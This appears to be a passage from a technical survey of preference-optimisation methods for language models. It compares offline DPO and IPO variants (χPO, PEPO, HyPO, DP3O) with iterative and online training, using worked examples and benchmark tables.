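Stopping early is the simplest remedy, but it requires knowing when to stop. In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' runs, neither the loss nor the implicit reward accuracy reliably predicted the win rate. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one. Other remedies change the loss or the data, for example by filtering the data by CHES score.

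#### Adding a likelihood term

The most direct change is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response:

−log σ(βh) − λ log π(y_w|x), with λ > 0.

The extra term breaks the tie from the start of the section. In the worked example, the preferred response has a log-probability of −57 under the first policy, where its log-ratio is +3, and −65 under the second, where its log-ratio is −5. The second policy's loss is therefore 8λ higher. In the refusal experiment, the extra term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more.

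Where the probability goes also depends on which responses the likelihood term includes. In the three-response example, if the ratio of y₁ to y₂ is fixed and the term covers only the preferred response, y₁, the loss is lowest when y₃ has zero probability. This choice avoids unfamiliar responses. *Preference as Reward* instead proposes using the data that trained the reference model, which preserves the model's earlier behavior. If those data contain the three responses equally often, the loss is lowest when y₃ keeps its reference probability of 1/3.

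#### A stronger penalty

Avoiding what the data don't cover is a form of *pessimism*, and theorists judge pessimistic methods by how much coverage they need. For a single prompt, the *concentrability* of a policy π is

C(π) = Σ_y π(y)²/π_data(y),

where π_data is the distribution of the stored responses. Suppose three responses make up 49%, 49% and 2% of the data. A policy that always gives the first has C ≈ 2, and one that always gives the third has C = 50. A method with a *single-policy* guarantee can compete with any policy whose own C is small. DPO's guarantee depends on the largest C of any policy, here 50, even if the best policy never uses the third response.

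Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to provide this protection. If a policy gives probability 0.5 to a response that had probability one in a million under the reference, the KL divergence is only about 6. The χ² divergence, which is the sum of π²/π_ref over all responses, minus 1, is about 250,000. When the stored responses come from the reference, the χ² divergence equals C(π) − 1, so a penalty on it is a direct penalty on poor coverage.

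Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) in the implicit reward with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). Making a response 20 times as likely as under the reference then takes a reward of about 23β instead of 3β, up to a constant that depends on the prompt. Of the two cases with h = 5, the one with log-ratios of +3 and −2 now has a gap of about 25, while the one with −5 and −10 still has a gap of about 5. The loss is therefore lower for the policy that keeps the preferred response likely.

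#### An ensemble that has to agree

χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference model wrote the stored responses. This is false for UltraFeedback, whose answers came from many models, including GPT-4. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) for data of unknown origin. It works as follows:

1. Split the preference pairs into L separate parts.
2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss, which infers a smaller reward difference from the same preferences. Each policy is a small set of extra weights on a shared model.
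3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, after a correction for the prompt, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

A response is likely only if every policy gives it a high probability. Suppose two policies give the three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.5). Without the correction, the minimums are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. The third response therefore gets 0.17, even though the second policy gave it 0.5.

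The table compares the assumptions behind the single-policy guarantees. It also gives the percentage of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons that each method, at its best epoch, won against the starting model when Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | What the guarantee assumes about the data and the policies | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a likelihood term | The data cover a known base policy well; the set of policies is convex and contains the optimum | 69.7 | 72.4 |
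| χPO | The stored responses come from the reference; the set of policies contains the optimum | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| PEPO | The source of the responses can be unknown, but the prompts and responses form a finite table | 76.1 | 87.2 |

All three guarantees also assume Bradley-Terry preferences, an assumption that can fail for the reasons in the previous section. With plain DPO, the win rate rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply. PEPO used two policies for the 7B models and three for Llama, and its win rate levelled off instead. Its lead over the other two methods is much larger than the standard errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points. But combining models can help in other ways, so pessimism may not explain the whole lead.

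The theorem itself has little bearing on language models. It requires a number of preference pairs that grows with the square of the number of possible responses, and a number of policies that grows with the logarithm of that square. For the 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens mentioned earlier, it would require more than 7,500 policies rather than two or three. Taking the minimum also won't correct a mistake that all the policies make, perhaps because they share a base model.

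PEPO also makes generation slower, since every policy has to score the text. Sampling exactly from the combined distribution can take many attempts when the policies differ, so the main experiments approximated it by taking the minimum across policies at each token. The result is not a single trained network, so developers can't easily train it further.

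## Fixed data compared with online reinforcement learning

χPO and PEPO guard against responses outside the data without sampling any during training. An online method can sample those responses, score them, and correct the policy if the scores are poor. This takes more computation, and since 2024 researchers have disagreed about why it usually gives better answers.

### What sampling adds

One policy in the previous section gave y₁ a probability of 0.012, y₂ 0.008, and y₃, which was missing from the data, 0.980. The IPO loss was at its minimum, so offline training would not change this policy. PPO would sample y₃ about 98% of the time and lower its probability if the reward model scored it poorly.

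PPO would also measure the KL penalty on those samples. With a uniform reference, the KL divergence here is 0.99, close to the maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10, so the penalty would pull the policy back toward the reference even if the reward model gave all three responses the same score. The penalty matters because the reward model was not trained on any comparison involving y₃ either, so its score for y₃ is only an extrapolation from other responses.

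A reward model can also score responses to prompts that have no human labels, as it did for PPO in the original DPO experiments.

In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that outside examples can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet produce reliably, while on-policy training improves behaviour in situations the model already reaches. If a model almost never solves a certain kind of problem, its own samples will rarely contain a solution to reinforce, but a pair in a fixed dataset can contain one.

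### What offline training saves

PPO keeps four large models in memory. DPO keeps two, or one if developers compute the reference's log-probabilities beforehand. Training with AdamW in a common mixed-precision setup takes roughly 16 bytes per trained parameter and 2 per frozen one. With 7-billion-parameter models, PPO would need about 224 GB for its policy and critic and 28 GB for its two frozen models, while DPO would need 112 GB for the policy and 14 GB for the reference. These figures exclude the memory for intermediate results. Training a small set of added weights instead of the whole network would lower them considerably.

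*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) reports training times for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and about 4,700 prompts. DPO took 0.92 hours. Iterative DPO took 2.67 hours because it also trained a preference model and ran three rounds of sampling and labelling. An offline method that used a preference model but no sampling took 1.55 hours. Sampling and labelling therefore added roughly 1.1 hours, more than the whole DPO run.

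Costs rise further when a response involves outside services. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the online algorithm GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter research agent, a model that searches the web repeatedly before it answers. Fifty training steps, at 20 to 30 minutes each, took 17 to 25 hours and cost about $350 in search fees. The bursts of searches also risked exceeding the providers' rate limits. Zhou and colleagues estimate that two other teams spent more than $2,900 and $4,300 on search fees during training.

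Offline training also has fewer settings to tune. Zhang and colleagues describe PPO as unstable and sensitive to implementation details, with many settings to choose. But someone still has to generate the stored responses, so offline training saves the most work when many training runs share one dataset.

### When stored responses are enough

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives a similar example in which the reference policy gives y₃ zero probability. A policy that gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss. The policy trained with PPO always outputs y₁, because any probability on y₃ would make the KL penalty infinite.

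That example assumes that raters always agree. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO can fail even without this assumption. Suppose the reference writes only y₁ and y₂, β is 0.1, and DPO's implicit rewards for both are too low by 0.01. The errors cancel in the log-ratio gap, so the policy predicts every comparison correctly. But each response has only e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 times its optimal probability, and the missing 9.5% goes to y₃, which the reference never writes, so the KL divergence is infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its KL divergence would be finite, though it could still be very large.

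Song and colleagues use examples like this to separate two coverage conditions. Both limit the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) to some constant C, and both assume that the stored responses come from the reference:

- **Global coverage** requires the limit to hold for every policy under consideration.
- **Local coverage** requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

They prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while RLHF needs only local coverage. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned rewards on stored responses, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order C√ε in both cases, but the coverage constant C can be much smaller under local coverage.

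Global coverage is very hard to satisfy. If every policy is allowed, one of them always produces the response that is least likely under the reference policy, so C would have to be at least 10^470 for 100-token responses.

RLHF can rely on the weaker condition because its policy can't move arbitrarily far from the reference. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between −R and R. As noted earlier, the best policy's gain in average reward must be at least as large as its KL penalty. That gain is at most 2R, so the KL divergence is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20.

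Even so, the best policy could make a response e^20, or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is useful only if C is reasonably small.

The proof also depends on bounded rewards. If the reward model could give y₃ an unlimited score, RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO has no comparable limit on its implicit rewards, so the theoretical advantage of RLHF comes from a bounded reward model as well as from sampling.

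#### Measuring the penalty without scoring the answers

Song and colleagues also built Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which has no reward model. It computes the DPO loss on stored pairs, then samples new, unlabeled responses from the current policy and uses them only to estimate the KL penalty. The table shows results on Reddit summaries, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL divergence from reference |
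|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The gain is clear for the larger model but only about twice its standard error for the smaller one. On general chat, HyPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%, though these runs trained only the last four layers. Measuring the KL divergence on fresh samples therefore helps by itself. But HyPO's win rates on summaries remained below PPO's, so the penalty doesn't seem to explain the whole gap.

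#### Extrapolating from features

These coverage conditions treat each response separately, but a network generalises between responses. Song and colleagues give an example in which a response's score depends on two features, which are (1, 0) for y₁, (½, ½) for y₂ and (0, 1) for y₃. All three responses start with equal probability. Suppose the data contain only y₁ and y₂, and raters prefer y₂.

Training then lowers the weight on the first feature and raises the weight on the second. When the gap between y₂ and y₁ reaches 1, the probabilities are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both stored responses have become less likely and y₃ more likely, which is another case of likelihood displacement. Whether this helps depends on whether the features reflect quality. If y₃ is the best response, DPO has made it the most likely one without training on it. If raters preferred y₂ for reasons unrelated to these features,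 DPO may have promoted a bad answer.

### A good response that the reference rarely writes

Besides correcting a policy's drift, fresh human labels can provide more comparisons involving good answers that the reference rarely gives. Suppose the reference gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts, raters prefer it to any other answer 90% of the time, and they have no preference among the others. If developers sample 10,000 pairs from the reference, only about 20 will compare the excellent answer with another one. At β = 0.4, a model fitted to 18 wins in those 20 comparisons would raise the answer's probability from 0.1% to about 20%. The next 10,000 pairs, sampled from the new policy, would then contain about 3,150 such comparisons.

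| Pairs collected | Comparisons involving the excellent answer | Standard error of its win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the reference | 20 | 6.7 percentage points |
| 10,000 more from the updated policy | 3,150 | 0.5 |
| 1.58 million from the reference | 3,150 | 0.5 |

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this advantage for log-linear policies. Its coverage number C compares how much response features vary under the best policy with how much they vary under the policy that generated the data. A large C means the differences that matter for the best policy rarely appear in the data.

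Let ε be the largest acceptable error in the policy's parameters. In the worst case, any method that samples only from the base policy needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons. On-policy DPO, which samples and labels a new batch each round, needs about R²/ε² or C log(R/ε), whichever is larger, where R limits the size of the parameters. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and smaller factors, this gives 100,000 comparisons when sampling only from the base policy and about 3,900 for on-policy DPO.

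The lower bound applies whatever loss the offline method uses, so changing the formula for DPO or IPO cannot avoid it, but better data can. Kim and colleagues design a varied, fixed distribution of prompts and responses. Mixing it equally with the current policy's samples removes the dependence on C, and two rounds are then enough. However, calculating this distribution requires solving an optimisation problem for every prompt.

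On-policy training still has to find the excellent answer first. If the first batch had only 100 pairs, the chance that at least one of them contained that answer would be 18%. The theorem therefore requires batches that are large enough given the base policy's coverage.

The theorem also requires correct labels for each new batch, which ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward model doesn't provide. A reward model fitted to the first 20 comparisons could label the next 3,150, but its labels would repeat what it had learned from those 20, so they couldn't reduce the 6.7-point error. The theorem therefore explains why collecting new human preferences helps, but not why PPO can beat DPO when both learn from the same preferences.

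#### Three rounds against three epochs

Kim and colleagues also compared the two approaches on general chat. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct and used an existing reward model to label pairs of its answers. They trained the offline version for three epochs on answers from the starting model. For the on-policy version, they generated new answers in each of three rounds.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
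|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.97 | 75.89 | 52.46 |
| Offline DPO, three epochs | 41.26 | 76.50 | 57.16 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83 | 76.80 | 53.62 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16 | 77.41 | 54.87 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44 | 77.33 | 55.54 |

On AlpacaEval 2, offline DPO achieved about 69% of the gain from on-policy training, but it did better than on-policy training on TruthfulQA. On-policy training also came out ahead in a similar experiment on Reddit summaries, which used five rounds or epochs and five repeated runs. In that experiment, offline DPO stopped improving early and declined after the first epoch.

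These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sampling from an improved policy. Each round also added newly labelled pairs, so the on-policy version was trained on several times as many distinct pairs as offline DPO. A fairer control would train offline DPO on the same number of distinct pairs, all sampled from the starting model.

### The same preferences, but better answers

In 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reported better results from PPO than from offline DPO, and *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* reported a clear advantage for online methods. The second paper's experiments suggested that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap. Policies trained offline were better at picking the preferred response in a pair than those trained online, but worse at writing responses.

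These results are puzzling if the reward model and DPO are trained on the same pairs. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model therefore can't contain more information about the raters than the comparisons it was trained on, and scoring new responses with it can't reveal any new preferences.

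Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, add a result about SPIN that makes the same point. They consider a variant that samples from the current policy at every step and replaces the logistic loss with a linear one. Apart from the usual supervised gradient, its update contains the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses. That average is

Σ_y π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0,

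because the probabilities always sum to 1. The variant's expected update is therefore identical to that of supervised fine-tuning, and the samples contribute only noise. SPIN's usual logistic loss weights each pair differently, so this equality doesn't apply to it.

Swamy and colleagues then tested whether an online advantage would survive in a controlled setting. They used Pythia models and Reddit summaries, with the same fine-tuned starting point, preference data, loss and training settings for both approaches. The offline version ran DPO on the stored pairs. The online version worked as follows:

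1. Train a reward model on the stored pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model.
2. Sample 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy.
3. Rank them with the reward model and pair the best with the worst.
4. Run DPO on the new pairs, using the policy that wrote them as the reference.

Across three runs, the online version won more often, as judged by GPT-4o. Both versions used DPO, so the gap isn't just a difference between PPO and DPO. Online training could also improve a policy that had already completed offline DPO more than a second epoch on the stored pairs did, so extra training steps don't explain the gap either.

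### Ruling out simpler explanations

Swamy and colleagues went through several proposed causes of the gap. None fully explained their results.

| Proposed cause | Evidence that it is not the whole cause |
|---|---|
| Feedback on the policy's own samples is more useful in itself | The labels come from a model fitted to the old pairs, and an exact calculation could in principle find that model's best policy without sampling |
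| Offline losses fail to keep the policy near the reference | Both versions used the same form of regularisation, and adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO doesn't completely close the gap |
| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Both versions used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved a DPO policy when all the stored responses came from one model |

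The test with extra prompts also suggests that being able to use unlabelled prompts helped little on this task. It might help more when the labelled prompts cover only a few kinds of request.

The last test supports offline training more than the table suggests. In this test, the fine-tuned starting model wrote all the stored responses, and GPT-4o labelled them. One round of online DPO from the starting model then only matched offline DPO. Part of the gap in the main experiment may therefore be due to who wrote the stored responses or how well they were labelled. Offline DPO also had an advantage because it learned directly from GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o judged the results.

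Another possibility is that separate reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues tested this by comparing an ordinary reward model with two other rewards, the policy's log-probability and DPO's implicit reward. The ordinary reward model was best at predicting preferences on held-out pairs, followed by the log-probability and then the implicit reward. When they used each to choose the best of N summaries, the ranking was the same for large N. So the ordinary reward model generalised better, but it was already better on familiar data, and that still needed an explanation.

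### When judging is easier than writing

A Sudoku solution is easy to check but can be hard to find. Swamy and colleagues propose that preference learning often has a similar *generation-verification gap*, in which a simple rule can recognise good answers but a policy that writes them is much more complex.

Suppose the raters' judgements follow a simple rule. Fitting a reward model finds the rule, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well under it. Together, the two stages search only among policies that are optimal for simple rules. DPO searches among all the policies the network can represent, including many that fit the stored pairs but aren't optimal for any simple rule. It therefore needs more data to find the right policy.

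Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF gives the same result as maximum likelihood restricted to these policies, if the policy network can represent the optimum and some further conditions hold. Nobody knows how to impose that restriction on DPO directly, so RLHF serves as an indirect way to impose it. Shi and colleagues' sparse-reward example, in which only a few of many features matter, follows the same logic.

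One objection is that the reward model and the policy usually have the same architecture, so neither is limited to a smaller set of functions. Swamy and colleagues reply that a large network can still learn a simple rule from few examples, because gradient descent tends to favour simple functions.

Swamy and colleagues' evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write comes from varying the size of the reward model. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing among N summaries as one the same size, and a much larger one brought no noticeable improvement. This fits the hypothesis, but noisy preference labels could also limit what a larger reward model learns. The results come from one task and one family of models. Swamy and colleagues claim only that, of the hypotheses they considered, they found the least evidence against this one.

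### Using the preference model without sampling

If the reward model is what matters, offline training should be able to benefit from it too. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training an explicit preference model on the stored pairs and using its predictions to soften the labels for DPO. Their method, DP3O (Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization), replaces the usual label of 1 for the preferred response with

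q = α + (1 − α)p,

where p is the explicit model's probability that this response wins. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO. If p = 0.8 and α = 0.2, then q = 0.84. The loss is lowest when σ(βh) = 0.84, which at β = 0.1 means h ≈ 16.6. Like IPO, DP3O therefore gives each pair a finite target, but the target depends on how clear the preference appears to be.

In the main experiment, a Mistral-based reward model defined the true preferences, relabelled pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and judged the results. The policies and explicit preference models started from the same Pythia 2.8B checkpoint. Iterative DPO sampled eight answers per prompt and used a third of the prompts in each of its three rounds. The table gives win rates against the starting model and against the preferred answers in the dataset.

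| Method | Against starting model | Against preferred answers | Average | Gain in true reward | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 1.22 | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.39 | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 1.71 | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closed half of the gap in average win rate and about a third of the gap in reward. It still trailed iterative DPO by almost five points, which is a substantial difference, although Zhang and colleagues call the two methods' performance comparable. The result supports the narrower conclusion that a separate preference model provides part of the benefit of iterative training even when the policy never generates a response.

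Softer labels alone don't explain the improvement. Two methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than DPO, with average win rates of 54.7% and 58.3%. Soft labels from an implicit preference model also gave worse results than those from an explicit one. The explicit model was more accurate at estimating preference probabilities and at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new answers.

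Fresh samples may explain the rest of the gap, but iterative DPO also trained on the best and worst of eight answers, which may be more informative than the stored pairs. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

Gains on public benchmarks were smaller. Mistral 7B scored 17.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after DP3O training on UltraFeedback, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Llama 3 8B scored 19.3%, compared with 18.2% for DPO. The DPO scores came from an earlier study by Meng and colleagues, so differences in setup may have affected the comparison.

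#### When the preference model is unreliable

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the main experiment after randomly reversing some labels. The table gives average win rates.

| Labels reversed | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 45% of the labels reversed, the pairs contain very little information about quality. Iterative DPO got worse in every round, and its final policy beat the starting model only 17% of the time. Each round treated the preference model's choices as correct, so the policy moved towards answers that the preference model wrongly ranked higher. Online training therefore needs a sufficiently accurate reward model, and with poor labels it can do more harm than offline training.

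### Where the explanations conflict

Coverage theory and the generation-verification explanation account differently for the gap between DPO and online reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues argue that the stored pairs don't stop DPO from favouring responses outside the data, so sampling is needed to control the policy. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but argue that DPO also learns preferences less accurately on the data it does have. DP3O's gains come without any sampling, which supports Swamy and colleagues' explanation for part of the gap. HyPO's gains come without a reward model, which supports Song and colleagues' explanation for another part. The two effects can coexist, and no experiment described here measures both in the same setup.

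Researchers also disagree about why explicit preference models are easier to learn. Swamy and colleagues attribute this to judging a response being a simpler task than writing one, while Zhang and colleagues point to the structure of the networks. An explicit model has a single output per response, while an implicit one adds up log-ratios over tokens and uses an output layer that covers the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that layer is 50,000 times as large as the explicit model's.

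Zhang and colleagues trained an implicit and an explicit reward model on randomly flipped preference labels. The implicit model memorised the labels completely, while the explicit one did no better than guessing. Random labels follow no simple rule, so the difference can't come from judging being easier than writing. It suggests that DPO's way of representing rewards makes overfitting easier on any task. This gives another reason for the better accuracy that Swamy and colleagues observed, though it doesn't refute the generation-verification explanation.

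A model that predicts preferences more accurately may not write better answers. DP3O improved on DPO at both, but the 2024 study of the performance gap found that offline policies generated worse answers than online ones despite being better at classification. Accuracy on stored pairs is therefore a poor way to choose between offline and online training, even if a more accurate preference model helps within either approach.

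### An offline research agent

Zhou and colleagues tested how well offline training works on long tasks with OffSeeker, an agent based on Qwen3 8B. They first fine-tuned it on 33,000 research sessions recorded from stronger models. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task, and another language model scored them. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave four pairs per task. After filtering, about 21,000 pairs remained for DPO.

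The table compares OffSeeker with agents from other teams. GAIA tests agents on general assistant tasks, BrowseComp on finding obscure facts online, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) on expert-level questions.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp, Chinese | BrowseComp, English | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, fine-tuned only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| OffSeeker 8B, with DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
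| WebExplorer 8B, with online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 |
| WebSailor 32B, with online RL | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | n/a |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, fine-tuned only | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, with online RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 |

OffSeeker matched or beat some agents trained with online reinforcement learning, including one four times its size on both BrowseComp tests. It scored higher than WebExplorer, an agent of the same size, on GAIA and HLE but lower on BrowseComp. These results show that offline training can produce a capable agent, but not that it works as well as reinforcement learning from the same starting point, because the agents differ in their base models and training data.

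The two versions of WebSailor-v2 suggest that online training can help a great deal. Reinforcement learning raised WebSailor-v2's scores by 7 to 16 points, while DPO raised OffSeeker's by 2 to 4. But online training changed the scores of DeepDive, a 9-billion-parameter agent, by less than a point, from 15.7 to 15.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp and from 5.6 to 6.3 on the English one.

Research agents may have more to gain from online training than chat models do. In other areas of reinforcement learning, interaction lets a system learn to recover from its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to a language model that can't revise what it has written. But an agent can notice that a search has failed and try another. OffSeeker's preference data provide some of this experience, because the pairs come from the fine-tuned model's own attempts.

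Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's additional search cost during training as zero, which excludes the searches needed to create the data. Their tasks took an average of 11.2 tool calls each, so 33,000 sessions would involve roughly 370,000 calls, not counting discarded sessions or the attempts used for DPO. They released the data publicly, so other teams can train on it without paying for those calls.

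## Adding fresh samples, and how the methods are used now

The DPO and IPO losses need two responses and a label. Neither formula depends on who wrote the responses or when, so developers can use the same loss to train on pairs the model has just written.

### Iterative and online DPO

In the simplest form of iterative DPO, which Kim and colleagues analyse, the latest policy generates two responses to each prompt in a new batch. An annotator, which can be a person, a reward model or another language model, picks the better response. DPO training on these pairs then produces the policy for the next round. The starting model remains the reference throughout, whereas SPIN replaces its reference each round.

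Online DPO shortens the round to a single training step. Kim and colleagues credit the version with an AI judge to Guo and colleagues (2024). The current policy generates two responses, the judge picks one, and a gradient step on −log σ(βh) updates the policy. The gradient calculation treats the two responses as fixed data. It leaves out the effect of changing the policy on the responses it will generate, so there is no need to backpropagate through the sampling.

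Generating responses during training brings back some of the work that DPO was meant to avoid. At every step, the policy has to generate text and the judge has to evaluate it. Developers can no longer compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training, because the responses don't exist yet. The judge can also be much larger than the model being trained. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter judge in their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Unlike PPO, though, online DPO doesn't need a critic.

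Fresh samples don't change DPO's goal if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reference model stays fixed. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under these conditions, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO, as it is of offline DPO. Sampling affects how closely the policy approaches that optimum.

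Replacing the reference changes the goal. If each round's policy becomes the next round's reference, each ideal round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) again. After T rounds the result is proportional to π_ref · exp(Tr/β), which is the optimum for a penalty of β/T. Five rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same ideal result as one round at β = 0.02.

| Method | When the model writes responses | Who labels them | Reference |
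|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | A batch per round | A person, reward model or AI judge | The starting model; some variants replace it |
| Online DPO | Every step | Usually an AI judge or preference model | The starting model |
| Online IPO | Every step | A trained preference model | The starting model |
| SPIN | One response per prompt each round | Nobody; the demonstration always wins | The previous round's model |

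### Online IPO as a game

Fresh samples change IPO's goal even when the reference stays fixed. Offline IPO scores a response by its average win rate w against μ, the policy that wrote the data. When both responses come from the current policy, that policy takes the place of μ, and the solution has to satisfy

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/β),

where p(y ≻ π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π itself. The policy now appears on both sides. Offline IPO finds the best reply to a fixed opponent, while online IPO comes to rest at a policy that is the best reply to itself.

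Calandriello and colleagues describe this as a game between two policies. Each player's payoff is its probability of winning the comparison, minus its own KL penalty, plus its opponent's KL penalty. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If online IPO reaches a policy that its updates leave unchanged, then both players using that policy is the equilibrium of this game.

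The earlier example of a sampler reversing IPO's ranking shows the difference. Raters prefer A to B 51% of the time and A to C 51% of the time, and they always prefer B to C. With a uniform reference, the solutions are:

| β | Offline IPO with uniform data: A, B, C | Online IPO: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17, 0.80, 0.03 | 0.47, 0.50, 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.04, 0.96, 0.00 | 0.54, 0.46, 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 |

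B does well offline because a third of its opponents are C. Online, the policy soon stops writing C, so B gains little from always beating it. At β = 0.1, however, the policy still writes C often enough to keep B slightly ahead, so the equilibrium doesn't always favour the response that most raters prefer.

Online sampling has no such effect when there are only two responses. IPO's gap is then (p − 0.5)/β whatever the sampler, and DPO's is log(p/(1 − p))/β. The two gaps are equal only at p = 0.5, which is why Calandriello and colleagues find that online DPO doesn't generally have the same equilibrium as online IPO.

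#### The link to Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues had already proposed a reinforcement-learning method for this game, Nash-MD, in 2023. It samples one response from the policy and another from an opponent, then adjusts the probability of the first according to its chance of winning. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if the opponent is the current policy, the expected update points in the same direction as online IPO's. On fresh samples, gradient descent on IPO's supervised loss is therefore a form of reinforcement learning by self-play. Unlike Nash-MD, IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in each pair, which can make its updates less noisy.

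Nash-MD can also use a more cautious opponent, a mixture of the policy and the reference. IPO-MD adopts this idea and draws both responses from a distribution proportional to

π(y)^(1−m) · π_ref(y)^m,

where m is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Setting m = 0 gives online IPO, and setting m = 1 trains the policy to beat the reference. For values in between, IPO-MD and Nash-MD have the same resting points but take different routes to them. At such a point, the mixture is the equilibrium of the game with a penalty of β/(1 − m), and the trained policy is a best reply to the mixture. With m = 0.25, that penalty is a third larger than β.

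Sampling whole responses from the mixture is intractable, for the same reason as sampling from the closed-form optimum. Calandriello and colleagues approximate it by mixing the two models' log-probabilities one token at a time. Paulus and colleagues instead sample from a model whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights. They train an attacker that rewrites prompts together with a defender that answers them, and they sample this way with both the IPO and DPO losses. They report that training was much more stable when they sampled from the averaged model than from the current one.

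#### The summarisation experiment

Calandriello and colleagues compared the online methods on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter policy. A 3-billion-parameter preference model, trained on about 93,000 comparisons, labelled the fresh pairs for every method except the plain reinforcement-learning baseline, which used a reward model. The online runs used twice as many processors as the offline ones.

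The preference model gave a probability p for each pair instead of picking one winner. The loss counted each pair in both orders, with weight p for one and 1 − p for the other. This gives each pair the finite target described in the two-response case above, under DPO as well as IPO. IPO's bounded target for pairs that look unanimous should therefore have been less of an advantage here than with single labels.

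The table shows how often PaLM 2 preferred the row method's summaries to the column method's, averaged over nine pairings of training runs.

| Online method | Against DPO | Against Nash-MD | Against SLiC | Against plain RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 60.8% | 62.1% | 60.8% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 60.8% | 59.4% | 77.8% |
| DPO | n/a | 52.0% | 49.3% | 72.7% |

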